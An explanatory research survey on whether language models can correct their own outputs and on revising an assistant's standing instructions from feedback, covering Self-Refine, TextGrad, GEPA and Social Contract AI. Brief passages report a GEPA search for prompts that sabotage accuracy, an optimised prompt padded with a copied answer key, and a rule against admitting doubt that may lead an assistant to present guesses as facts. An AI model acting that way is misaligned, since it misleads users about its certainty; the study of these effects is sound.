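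Huang and colleagues also found a fault in one of the Self-Refine experiments. In the task with the list of concepts, the prompt for the first draft did not clearly tell the model to use all of them, but the critic checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues stated this requirement clearly in the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered 81.8 per cent of the concepts, compared with the 67 per cent that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Applying Self-Refine to these better drafts lowered the score to 75.1 per cent. At least part of the original gain had therefore come from giving the clear requirement only to the critic.

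Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the wider literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found similar problems. They classed the HotPotQA experiment in Reflexion as unrealistic because it relied on the true answers, but accepted the household and programming experiments, where the simulation or the running code supplied real evidence. They found no reliable demonstration that prompting alone could get a model to correct itself in general tasks. Revision did work with trustworthy outside feedback, and in some tasks where checking is much easier than answering. One such task is listing politicians born in New York, because the model can check the names one by one. They concluded that the main difficulty is producing the feedback, since models can generally act on good feedback.

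### Tests on newer models

Models have improved a lot since then, and many now work through a problem at length before they answer, which lets them catch some errors along the way. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that even models with no special training as reasoning models recovered from mistakes that researchers had planted in their reasoning. This leaves fewer easy mistakes for a second pass to find. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that correction methods could raise accuracy on complex problems, but that reasoning models gained little from them and took much longer. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), weaker models repaired a larger share of their errors than a stronger one did, possibly because the stronger model's errors were harder to fix.

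The most recent results are more favourable to self-correction than those of 2023. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview without outside feedback. Averaged over the models, accuracy rose on every benchmark. The clearest gains were on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On these, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent, and it changed no right answers to wrong ones. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, which are much harder to check, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6 per cent of all answers but changed 9.3 per cent from right to wrong, for a net gain of about one percentage point. In a word game with no single correct move, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first idea in about 99 per cent of turns and did worse as a result.

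Lee and colleagues used tasks closer to writing an email. Each of their 1,000 problems, which included essays and legal questions, had a checklist of about ten criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. Without feedback, four rounds of revision barely changed the pass rate of any of the 34 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5 to 31.3 per cent and GPT-5 from 27.5 to 29.1.

The researchers then varied how much they told Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reached 75.8 per cent when they gave it the full checklist without saying which items it had failed, and 94.7 per cent when they named the failed items after each round. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 per cent with the failed items named, compared with 20.8 per cent on its own. When the researchers disclosed half of the checklist items, the models mostly fixed those and continued to miss the rest. The size of these gains calls for some caution,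 because many of the checklists derive from model answers and a failed item can give away part of the solution.

The claim that models cannot correct themselves is too broad for the models of 2026, which can do it quite well when the task gives them something to check their work against. The older finding largely holds for tasks where models don't know the criteria, although the tests showing this predate the strongest current models.

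### Why a user's wish is different

The debate is mostly about problems with a right answer, and Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that revision may work for style or safety, because models judge these more reliably, and they count a user's own comments as outside feedback. The email user's complaint is therefore outside feedback. Her wish is not in the assistant's input, and the assistant can't work it out by thinking more carefully about the rescheduled meeting.

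Information theory makes the point precisely. Write I(z; f | conversation) for the number of bits that feedback f adds about the hidden goal z, beyond what the conversation already contains. A model that criticises its own email has only the conversation and its fixed weights to go on. Its criticism can vary from one run to the next, but this variation has nothing to do with what she wants, so

I(z; f_self | conversation) = 0

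The user's reaction does depend on z: in the earlier example with four possible rules, her complaint about the length provided one bit.

A critic can guess what a user wants. If 80 per cent of users like short emails to colleagues, a critic who always writes "too long" will be right for those users and will spoil the email for the rest. But an assistant that wrote short emails from the start would do equally well, without the extra round. Madaan and colleagues' email example, in which the writer softens "Send me the data ASAP" into a polite request, works because most people share that norm, so the model can apply it without knowing anything about the particular user.

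Self-criticism can still help an assistant follow preferences the user has already stated. If the user has asked for two sentences and the assistant writes four paragraphs, a second look can catch the oversight, much as it did when Gemini 2.5 Pro had the checklist.

A reward model is an intermediate case. It adds outside information because it is trained on many people's judgements, but that information is about what people in general tend to like. If it scores detailed drafts higher, as the results on length suggest it might, it could rank a two-sentence email to Sam last. The assistant would then explain why the four-paragraph version is better, and the next drafts would move further from what this user wants.

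Her reaction helps only if it is truthful, and it may not be if a simulated user drifts out of its role. A truthful reaction can also be incomplete. If she dislikes both the length and the formal greeting but mentions only the length, Lee and colleagues' test with partial feedback suggests that she will get a short email that still has a formal greeting. This is an extrapolation, because their checklists contain marking criteria rather than personal wishes, but it fits the information argument, since the assistant has no evidence about the greeting.

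### What disappears when the conversation ends

Suppose that on Monday the user complains about the four paragraphs to Sam and gets two sentences instead. Then she closes the window. On Tuesday she starts a new conversation, and the assistant's answer comes from

p_W(answer | s_1, new request)

with the same weights W and the same instructions s_1 as on Monday morning. The assistant is as likely to write four paragraphs as it was before she complained. Over ten conversations she may have to make the same complaint ten times.

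Test-Time Preference Optimization has the same limitation. It starts afresh with each question, so its total computation grows with the number of questions. Li and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 9.3 quadrillion calculations per question, compared with 72,840 quadrillion for a training run that uses the same kind of feedback. At that rate, it would use as much computation as the training run after about 7,800 questions.

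Reflexion keeps its reflections, but only for another attempt at the same task. The location of the lamp is useful only in that room, and a reflection such as "cut Sam's email to two sentences" is useful mainly if she asks for that email again. To help with other emails, the lesson has to be more general and be added to text that is included in later conversations, such as the standing instructions.

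When the system stores nothing, this user has to repeat her complaints, and the reviser never sees them together. Monday's complaint shows that she wants emails to colleagues to be short. If she asks for an email to a friend on Friday and finds it too brief, that complaint shows that she wants longer emails to friends. A reviser that reads only Friday's conversation could reasonably conclude that she likes all her emails long.

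## Rewriting the standing instructions from criticism

A lesson in the standing instructions carries over to later conversations, but it is harder to write than a revision of a single answer. The reviser must turn a remark about one email into a rule for future emails, and a bad rule will make all of them worse.

### Learning from one conversation at a time

Meta-Prompt, Noah Goodman's 2023 loop with the pasta example, is about the simplest way to rewrite standing instructions from criticism. The reviser answers a fixed prompt about what the assistant should remember about this user and what, if anything, the user always wants. The new instructions, meant to satisfy the user in as few exchanges as possible, are the only memory carried between episodes. Shinn (2023), who led the work on Reflexion, cited Meta-Prompt in a talk under the heading "Verbal RL", because words replace the numerical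 rewards used in reinforcement learning.

The fixed prompt includes a warning not to forget important details in the current instructions, but in the code that LangChain published, the reviser receives only the conversation t_k, not the current instructions s_k. This does no harm in the pasta example, which needs only one revision, but the email user needs two. After her first complaint, the reviser might write "Keep emails to colleagues short." After her second, it would receive only a conversation about emailing a friend, and it could replace that line with "Write detailed emails to friends." A developer can prevent this by adding s_k to the reviser's input.

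In the second episode of the pasta example, the user objected that the answer was too long, asked again for a poem, and finally declared success. The program stops without revising the instructions once the user is satisfied, so it never added her preference for a shorter answer. A user who ends up satisfied may still have explained much of what she wants along the way, and a program that revises only after failures will miss it.

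Meta-Prompt also does not test the new instructions before using them. OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a guide for developers, adds such a test to a similar loop. People or a judge model evaluate an agent that summarises sections of a document, and a model rewrites the agent's prompt based on their feedback.

### From many comments to a few criteria

An assistant with thousands of users receives far too many comments for a reviser to follow one by one, and many of them make the same point. Yuan, Cho and Weston (2024), in *System-Level Natural Language Feedback*, combined users' comments on BlenderBot 2, a chatbot that searches the internet before it answers. The chatbot wrote both a search query and a reply, and the researchers dealt with the two separately:

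1. Software grouped comments with similar meanings, using a standard clustering method.
2. Human experts read the groups, merged some of them and wrote a short list of criteria for a good query or reply.
3. GPT-3.5 rewrote queries and replies that had dissatisfied users, with the criteria in its prompt.
4. The researchers trained the chatbot on the rewritten versions that passed a quality check.

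About 5,100 comments on search queries became four criteria, such as using common words and being specific. Nearly 14,000 comments on replies became three: base the answer on the search results, keep to the point and sound confident.

The last step changes the chatbot's weights, so the final chatbot's improvement is not evidence for revising text alone. The third step is more relevant because GPT-3.5's weights stayed fixed while the researchers added one criterion at a time. A classifier trained on users' ratings predicted that 74.1 per cent of rewritten replies would satisfy a user with a basic instruction about tone and length, and 77.0 per cent with all three criteria. The share that GPT-3.5 judged helpful rose from 81.4 to 86.6 per cent. Search queries improved less, from 61.5 to 62.7 per cent.

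Some criteria worked against each other. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to use simple and common words, the share of queries that were specific enough fell from 84.2 to 80.8 per cent. The rule about confidence came from the 4 per cent of comments that complained that the chatbot kept opening with "I am not sure" or "I don't know". Adding a rule against these openings raised predicted satisfaction by about two points, but the share of replies supported by the search results fell from 88.8 to 87.2 per cent. That fall may be due to chance, but a rule against admitting doubt could plausibly lead an assistant to present guesses as facts.

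Yuan and colleagues got better rewrites when they combined the general criteria with the user's comment on the particular answer. Replies also stayed closer to the search results when the comments came from people rather than from GPT-3.5.

Pooling complaints works best for faults that bother nearly everyone. The email user's two complaints, "too long" and "too short", would probably end up in different groups, and a reader could easily conclude that opinions differ and ask for emails of medium length, which would suit neither Sam nor her friends. Finding the rule requires knowing that both complaints came from one person and who each email was for. Systems that keep notes for each user, as in "Learning one person's preferences from corrections", keep the two complaints together. Social Contract AI, the subject of "Learning a group's shared norm from simulated users", instead uses a reviser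 to infer one set of rules for everyone.

### Gradients made of words

Human experts wrote the criteria for BlenderBot 2, but in many later methods a model writes them. Some of these methods use terms from training. The best known are ProTeGi (Pryzant and colleagues, 2023) and TextGrad (published in *Nature* in 2025). *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) matches each verbal step to the calculus that inspired it. Let ŷ be the assistant's answer to a question x, y the correct answer, and s the standing instructions, as before.

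| Step in training | What it computes | Verbal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, L(x, y, ŷ) | How bad the answer is | A text that sets out the question, the answer given and the correct answer, or a model's critique |
| Gradient for the answer, ∂L/∂ŷ | How the loss changes as the answer changes | A model describes how the answer should change to get a better evaluation |
| Chain rule, ∂L/∂s = (∂ŷ/∂s)(∂L/∂ŷ) | How the loss changes as the parameters change | A model describes how the instructions should change to produce that better answer |
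| Update, s′ = s − α ∂L/∂s | New parameters, a small step away | A model rewrites the instructions using this advice |

For the email user, the loss is her complaint about the four paragraphs. The verbal gradient for the answer might be "cut this to two sentences", and the chain rule would turn it into "tell the assistant to be brief with colleagues". The verbal version combines advice from several examples by joining it into one longer text, whereas in training a developer adds up the gradients before making an update.

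TextGrad extends the chain rule to systems that call a model several times. If a research assistant writes a poor report because it searched for the wrong thing, TextGrad can use criticism of the report to revise the search instructions. ProTeGi bases its critiques on small batches of examples and keeps several of the best prompts at each step.

The analogy breaks down at the update. In calculus, if g is the gradient and the step size α is small enough, a step changes the loss by approximately

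L(s − αg) − L(s) ≈ −α‖g‖²

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries of g. This is never positive, so a small enough step lowers the loss whenever the gradient isn't zero. The verbal method has no α and no such guarantee. A reviser may replace the whole text at once, and the same complaint can lead to different advice on different runs.

### Wrong answers that did no harm

Gradient training depends on correct labels. If a developer trains a model for long enough on questions with wrong answers, it learns the wrong answers. Melcer and colleagues reasoned that wrong answers should also ruin verbal revision if its feedback really behaves like a gradient. They tested this with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three datasets:

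- GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions
- Web of Lies, puzzles about which of three characters are telling the truth, where the answer for a character is occasionally "unknown"
- Multistep Arithmetic, problems that use newly invented mathematical operators

Each run began with a simple instruction, such as "Answer the given multiple choice question." The model revised it ten times, looking at three training questions each time. In the unvalidated runs, the new instructions always replaced the old ones. In the validated runs, the model wrote three versions, and the software kept the best one only if it scored higher than the current instructions on 50 separate questions. Each setting had 30 unvalidated runs but only five validated ones, because validation used many more tokens. Even so, the model calls for the whole study cost about $42,500.

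To make the wrong answers, the researchers picked the next option in the science questions, generated random answers to the puzzles and added a random number between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic results. Each question always had the same wrong answer, so the reviser could in principle have learned it. The researchers tested the procedure in the table and a simpler one in which the model reads the evaluation and rewrites the instructions in a single step.

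In 12 comparisons across the three datasets, training on wrong answers never significantly reduced accuracy. Leaving out the answers did reduce it in the unvalidated Web of Lies runs, with both the full procedure (p < 0.0001) and the single step (p = 0.0022), but not on the other datasets. The full procedure beat the single step only in the unvalidated Web of Lies runs (p = 0.0037). If the chain rule were important, the full procedure should have beaten the single step more consistently.

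These results are much stronger for the unvalidated runs. If wrong answers lowered accuracy by 0.8 standard deviations, usually considered a large effect, an unvalidated comparison with 30 runs per setting had a 79 per cent chance of detecting the loss. A validated comparison, with five runs per setting, had only a 12 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the four comparisons on a dataset would detect a loss of that size was 96 per cent, but smaller losses could have gone unnoticed. Another test did suggest that wrong answers in the validation questions lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic.

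According to Melcer and colleagues, the most likely explanation is that revisions mostly improve the format and general method of the answers. A typical revision was an instruction to reason step by step, to avoid concluding "unknown" or to be concise enough to stay within the length limit. Revisions rarely contained an insight from a particular question. In a longer test with 100 revisions, accuracy on the training questions was about the same after ten passes through them as after one. The model also failed to learn the wrong answers.

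Another comparison supports this explanation. When the researchers asked the model to improve the instructions without showing it any questions, accuracy still rose on GPQA and Multistep Arithmetic. Revisions based on examples did better than these on Multistep Arithmetic and in the unvalidated Web of Lies runs. The conversations therefore gave the reviser useful information, such as how the assistant tended to fail, even if the correct answers added little.

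One of the best Web of Lies prompts improved accuracy with a false statement. A critic model wrote that a puzzle had a definite answer for every character, though one was undetermined. The reviser turned this into an instruction that such puzzles always have definite answers. This raised the score because Claude had answered "unknown" much too often. When the reviser was given the true answers, it usually wrote milder and more accurate advice to try several approaches before answering "unknown", but Claude often gave up early anyway.

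All three datasets have right answers, and Claude could work out many of them once the instructions encouraged it to be careful. It cannot work out the email user's taste by being careful. If her complaints were reversed and she objected to Sam's email being too short, the reviser would probably write "Make emails to colleagues longer", and Claude could not tell from its training that this was wrong. By the information argument from the previous section, false feedback should therefore do more damage when the goal is a hidden preference.

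A simulated user makes this prediction easy to test. The experimenter can reverse the complaints in half of the runs while scoring the assistant against the true z. If reversing the complaints doesn't lower the scores, the revisions have given the assistant good general habits but little information about this user.

### Keeping more than one set of instructions

Melcer and colleagues also looked at why validation sometimes helped on Web of Lies. Accepting a single revision only when it improved the validation score was no better than accepting every revision, but choosing the best of five was significantly better (p = 0.0014). The benefit seemed to come mainly from having more chances to find a good prompt, at least in that setting.

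Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, build their method around this kind of search. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto: the software maintains a population of prompts and selects among them with an idea from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and the software scores the starting prompt on the selection set.
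2. The software picks a prompt from the pool as the parent and runs the assistant with it on a few examples from the feedback set.
3. An evaluator returns a score and written comments, which can include error messages or a list of failed requirements.
4. A model reads the prompt, the full record of what the assistant did and the comments. It works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. The software tries the new prompt on the same few examples. If the score has gone up, it scores the prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.
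6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. The prompt with the best average on the selection set wins.

The unusual part is how the software picks the parent. Let v_(k,i) be the score of prompt k on example i. The software finds the best score for each example, keeps the prompts that achieve it somewhere, and removes any prompt that another one matches everywhere and beats at least once. If n_k is the number of examples on which prompt k is best, then

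P(prompt k is the parent) = n_k / Σ_j n_j

Suppose the email user's selection set contains three emails to colleagues and one to a friend. "Keep emails short" scores 1 on each colleague email and 0 on the friend's, for an average of 0.75. "Write detailed emails" gets the opposite scores and averages 0.25. "Keep emails fairly short" scores 0.8 on each colleague email and 0 on the friend's, so it is redundant because it never beats "Keep emails short". A method that always revised the prompt with the best average would never return to "Write detailed emails". GEPA picks that prompt a quarter of the time because it scores best on the friend's email, which is one of the four.

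Keeping two prompts that each contain half of a rule doesn't combine the halves. An optional merge step takes different components from different prompts, such as the search instructions from one and the writing instructions from another, but it doesn't combine two sentences within a component. The reviser could complete the rule "Write detailed emails" only after a complaint about a colleague's email.

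Agrawal and colleagues compared selection methods on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA's selection raised the average score by 12.44 points. Always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.05 points, and keeping only the top four prompts, as ProTeGi does, raised it by 5.11. On one task, always revising the best prompt lowered the score from 36.90 to 30.44 per cent.

The test in step 5 is easy to pass by luck. Suppose each of three examples is a pass or a fail, the assistant has an even chance on each, and a revision makes no difference. The new prompt will still score higher than its parent about 34 per cent of the time. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) points out that a prompt that scores higher on the few examples it came from may do no better than its parent on the full set. It can leave other errors in place or break something that used to work.

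Chen and colleagues improved the search by replacing at most one of the three examples the reviser sees with one that targets a known weakness of the parent. On six benchmarks, their method reached higher average validation scores than GEPA's default with the same number of runs. Filling the whole batch with difficult or neglected cases helped early on, but the advantage didn't reliably last. For the email user, three emails to colleagues would suggest that she likes everything short, and the resulting rule would pass its test. Replacing one with an email to a friend would give the reviser a chance to see the exception before writing the rule.

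### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that updates a model's weights. In GRPO, the model tries each problem several times, and the update makes attempts with above-average scores more likely. GRPO uses only each attempt's score, whereas GEPA's reviser also reads the record and the comments. The table gives the scores of Qwen3 8B.

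| Task | What it tests | Start | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several articles | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer | Finding evidence for claims | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| PUPA | Delegating requests without exposing private details | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition maths | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
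| LiveBench-Math | Maths | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

The paper's summary says GEPA beat GRPO by 6 per cent on average and by up to 20 per cent. These are percentage points, and the largest gap in the table is 19 points, on HotpotQA. GRPO beat GEPA by 6 points on AIME-2025.

The claim that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO comes from IFBench. A run is one attempt at one example, including the scoring. GRPO used 24,000 runs for each task, while GEPA found its best IFBench prompt after 678. But nobody could know at that point that the search wouldn't find a better one, and the complete search took 3,593 runs, about seven times fewer than GRPO. IFBench was also the task on which GEPA improved least, by 1.7 points over the starting prompt. GEPA's efficiency is still impressive, and most of its runs went into scoring candidates, not producing feedback.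 However, even a few hundred runs would be a lot of work for a person who has to read the answers and complain about them, which is one reason to simulate the user.

The comparison with GRPO covers only one small model, although the results were similar when GRPO adjusted all the weights instead of a small added set. GEPA also raised the average for the stronger GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.03 to 65.22, while TextGrad reached 59.14. Prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.03 without any changes, which is good evidence that instructions can carry over from one model to another.

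None of the six tasks has a hidden preference. IFBench is fairly close in form, since a user might well ask for a particular length or layout, but the request states the requirement and a program checks the result. PUPA's score combines the quality of the reply with how well the system protects private details, and the privacy norm is the same for every user. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA could also use written explanations from human graders. For now, the comparison shows that written feedback can be more efficient than scores on tasks with a clear standard, but it is only indirect evidence that the same holds for personal taste.

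The researchers also ran the search in reverse, looking for instructions that would lower the score while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt for GPT-5 Mini included the statements that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. The model's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because it ended its responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an answer. Ordinary clutter is unlikely to do this much damage, since the researchers were looking for harmful text. But the result is a reason to be careful with revisers that leave details from one user's request, such as a pasta recipe, in the instructions used for everyone.

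### How steady the gains are

Prompt search involves a lot of chance, so one successful run doesn't show how often the method works. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated GEPA from three random starting points, or seeds, on an agent that searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. The agent used GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 revised its instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored higher when its citations worked, were relevant and supported the claims.

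The researchers kept the topics separate. They used 24 questions for feedback, 24 for selection and 500 for the final test, and no topic appeared in more than one of these sets. The improvement on the final test was significant for every seed:

| Seed | Gain on the selection questions | Gain on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The average gain on new topics was 0.107. In the first run, the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, with 287 questions improving, 147 getting worse and 66 staying the same. The gains on the selection questions were larger in every run. The researchers attribute this mainly to luck in picking the winner, a problem discussed in "What happens when the critic rewards the wrong thing".

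Nearly half the text of the winning instructions from the first run was an answer key, with training questions next to their answers and web addresses. This could have explained the inflated scores, so Lumer and colleagues tested the agent on the exact questions in the feedback set. It gained only 0.090, hardly more than on new topics. It also answered no more of them correctly than before, so copying the answers had made the instructions longer but not more useful.

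The useful part was a few general rules: put the answer first, attach one claim to each citation, check that the page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. On 100 questions, a shorter version with these rules but no answer key gained 0.047 over the starting prompt, compared with 0.083 for the full version. The test was small, so both the shorter version's gain and the difference between the two versions could have been chance. A developer who already knew the rules might have got much of the benefit by writing them down.

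Lumer and colleagues also varied the feedback. Average performance on new topics rose by 0.075 from the starting level when the reviser received separate comments on each aspect of the citations, but fell by 0.021 when it received only an overall score. Each version had only two seeds, so the numbers are rough, but the result is consistent with the case for verbal feedback.

This seems to conflict with the finding that wrong answers did no harm. The difference may be that GPT-5.4 could not know which citation faults the judge would penalise, while Claude already knew how to approach a science question. If so, the email user is more like the citation judge, because her standard is also hidden from the assistant.

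### When an agent meets each task only once

GEPA can return to the same examples as often as its budget allows. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Yusen Hu's 2026 Carnegie Mellon thesis, studies agents that can't revisit examples. It builds on Zhang and colleagues' Agentic Context Engineering, in which a reviser model records lessons from each task in a growing "playbook" for the agent. Hu first tried to improve the reviser by letting it keep its own information between tasks. One version started with information from practice tasks that it could retry.

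Neither version reliably beat the original method on AppWorld, a benchmark whose tasks are similar and use the same tools. With a smaller model, the extra information led to a much longer playbook and worse results, possibly because nobody pruned the playbook. Hu then tried the original method on Toolathlon, where the tasks are harder and more varied, and found no consistent advantage over agents that learned nothing. The email user's requests fall somewhere between these two benchmarks. She writes to Sam often enough for a rule about him to be useful, but a lesson from a single unusual email may never apply again.

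To find out why agents often failed 74 Toolathlon tasks, Hu examined the task records with an automated procedure. It reported a problem with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, but a well-supported fault in the agent in only 35. Hu chose these tasks because agents failed them often, so the results do not show how common such problems are across the benchmark. In the 39 tasks without a well-supported agent fault, a reviser that treated a failing score as proof of an agent error would have changed the agent's instructions to correct a mistake that the audit did not find.

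## Learning a group's shared norm from simulated users

People in a group often follow norms that none of them has written down, so an assistant that joins them may not learn of a norm until it breaks one and someone complains. In Social Contract AI, Fränken and colleagues had a reviser watch simulated users interact, infer the norm they seemed to share, and write it into an assistant's instructions. They presented the study as a proof of concept at a 2023 workshop on socially responsible language modelling.

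Fränken and colleagues point out that the written principles in Constitutional AI may reflect their creators' preferences, and that a principle can be hard to apply when a request has more than one reasonable reading. Their own system has a single fixed rule, the "meta-principle", which is to find out the group's norms and make the assistant follow them.

### A norm that shows up as a number

The study uses the ultimatum game, which economists have run with volunteers since 1982. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if not, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. People usually offer more than that and are less willing to accept low offers. *Benchmarking large language model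 agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gives an average offer of 40 per cent and a rejection rate of 16 per cent, both taken from earlier meta-analyses.

The game suits this kind of experiment because a norm about sharing can be measured from the offers. A proposer who offers 8 of 48 dollars, for example, is sharing about 17 per cent. The experimenter can compare the assistant's share with the users' share without using a judge model.

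### The users, the reviser and the assistant

Each simulated user is a separate copy of a language model with a short hidden policy, such as "be selfish when making offers". This policy is the hidden goal z. Fränken and colleagues used three policies (selfish, altruistic and fair), and each user kept the same policy throughout a simulation.

Two models share the work on the other side. The reviser reads records of the games and writes a short policy. The assistant plays the game and sees only that policy. It doesn't see the meta-principle or any earlier game, and a fresh copy of the model plays each time. Whatever the assistant learns about the group therefore has to pass through the written policy. A round goes as follows:

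1. The assistant receives the current policy, s_k. The first one is random.
2. The users play eight games with each other. The assistant plays two games with users, one as proposer and one as responder.
3. The software adds the records of these games, τ_k, to the history.
4. The reviser reads a fixed prompt m and the history, and writes the policy for the next round.

In symbols,

H_(k+1) = H_k ∪ τ_k

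s_(k+1) ~ π_R(· | m, H_(k+1))

where H_k is the history before round k, and π_R gives the reviser's probability of writing each possible policy. The sign ~ means that the new policy is a draw from those probabilities. The prompt also includes the previous policy, which the code for Meta-Prompt left out.

The fixed prompt gives the reviser a lot of help. It states that the users share a principle, though they may not all have the same one, and asks for a principle that would make the assistant behave exactly as they do. The principle must be short and "as GENERAL as possible", and it can't mention the game, offers, or particular amounts and currencies. If the assistant's behaviour differs from the users', the reviser should not be afraid to push it "TO THE EXTREME". The prompt also warns that the principles might not be the most ethically just ones.

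Fränken and colleagues used gpt-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, throughout. They set its temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most probable token at every step, so the same input should give nearly the same output each time. They ran 20 simulations of five rounds for each setting, usually choosing the currency and the amount at random for each simulation.

### What the assistant picked up

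As their policies required, the selfish simulated users offered nothing and the altruistic ones offered everything. The assistant's first offers were close to an even split, which Fränken and colleagues attribute to the random starting policy and to GPT-4's tendency to make fair offers unless prompted otherwise. After one revision, its offers closely matched the users' in all three kinds of group. The match with the fair group is little evidence of learning, because the assistant's offers there were already roughly right before the revision.

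Learning was slower when the researchers replaced the eight games between users with eight games between copies of the assistant. The information argument for self-criticism predicts this, because games between copies add no information about z. In each round of this version, the reviser saw only one offer from a user.

The researchers also mixed selfish and altruistic users in one group. When 80 per cent of the users were selfish, about 80 per cent of the simulations ended with a selfish policy and about 20 per cent with an altruistic one. The shares of policies and users also roughly matched when 20 per cent of the users were selfish and when the group was evenly divided. These figures are rough because each setting had only 20 simulations. If exactly 16 of the 20 produced a selfish policy, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 58 to 92 per cent.

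Two other tests went less well. In one, the reviser learned a selfish policy from games about dollars, and the assistant then divided grams of medicine. The researchers had arbitrarily given the assistant an altruistic prior, a default to fall back on. Its offers were still selfish with dollars but moved strongly towards the default with medicine, although only the currency in its prompt had changed. Learning from amounts below 1,000 and testing on amounts such as two billion had a similar effect.

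In a separate run, the researchers asked the assistant for its reasons. It offered 22 of 33 litres of baby formula and explained that formula matters to infants' well-being, so it should be more altruistic than its earlier principle suggested. This explanation is sensible, though it may not describe what actually produced the offer.

Whether the medicine result is a failure depends on the group. The simulated users were told to be selfish unconditionally, so the assistant failed to copy them. But a group of people might well keep dollars for themselves and share medicine, and then the assistant would have done better by departing from its policy. The reviser could not have recorded this difference, because it had seen only dollars and had to leave currencies out of the policy. Meta-Prompt's reviser made the opposite mistake with its line about pasta. A useful rule for the email user has to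 mention colleagues and friends, and a reviser told to be as general as possible might remove those words.

In the other test, the users' words didn't match their actions. One altruist gave away all 16 dollars and added, "You better be grateful for this generous offer, you ungrateful swine!" Selfish users kept nearly everything while flattering the responder. In both cases the assistant learned more slowly, and with the rude altruists its offers were still lower than the users' after five rounds.

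This may have been less of an error than the scoring makes it look. The prompt is a request for the principle behind how the users treat others, and someone who insults people while giving them money treats them well in one respect and badly in another. A reviser could reasonably give some weight to the insult, but only the amount of money given counted towards the score. The finding still matters for feedback in words, because people can be brusque about a draft they mostly like or polite about one they will never use.

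### The policy as a draw from a posterior

Fränken and colleagues give their loop a theoretical reading that goes further than the experiments. It begins with Bayes' rule. Before seeing any games, an observer assigns each possible norm z a probability P(z), the prior. After seeing the history H, the probabilities become

P(z | H) ∝ P(H | z) · P(z)

which is the posterior. Norms that make the observed games likely gain probability, and the others lose it.

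An observer who also has to act can use posterior sampling, the simplest form of which is called Thompson sampling. At the start of each round, the observer draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior, acts as though it were true for the whole round, and then updates the posterior with what happened. Early on, the draws vary, so the observer tries different hypotheses. As evidence accumulates, most of the probability concentrates on one hypothesis and the observer's behaviour settles down. For some well-defined problems, mathematicians have proved that this method keeps the total loss from mistakes low.

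On this reading, each policy the reviser writes is one draw from the posterior, and the assistant then does what would be best if that draw were right. The system doesn't calculate any probabilities, and Fränken and colleagues describe the sampling as implicit. They acknowledge that the proofs rely on explicit probability models, which their system lacks.

In the mixed groups, the policies varied across the 20 runs in the proportions expected from sampling. This variation must have come largely from differences in the input, such as the currency, the amount and the starting policy, because the temperature was 0 and the reviser should have written nearly the same policy if it received the same history twice. A true posterior sampler, by contrast, would give different answers to the same history whenever the evidence left room for doubt.

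The proportions are a problem too. Suppose the reviser assumes that the group has one norm, considers selfish and altruistic equally likely at first, and expects each user to depart from the norm 10 per cent of the time. It then sees six selfish offers and two altruistic ones. The odds in favour of a selfish norm are

(0.9⁶ · 0.1²) / (0.9² · 0.1⁶) = 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1

so draws from this posterior would be selfish in practically every run, not in 80 per cent of them. A match with the group's proportions would make sense if the reviser were predicting how one randomly chosen member behaves, and the paper's appendix does mention a predictive distribution of this general kind. It would make equal sense if the reviser simply picked one game and described it. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

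Later work by one of the same researchers gives another reason for doubt. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) explicitly implemented posterior sampling with three language models. One keeps a written summary of what the system knows and how uncertain it is, another draws a hypothesis from the summary, and the third acts on the hypothesis. They call the summary a posterior but note that it differs from a statistical posterior.

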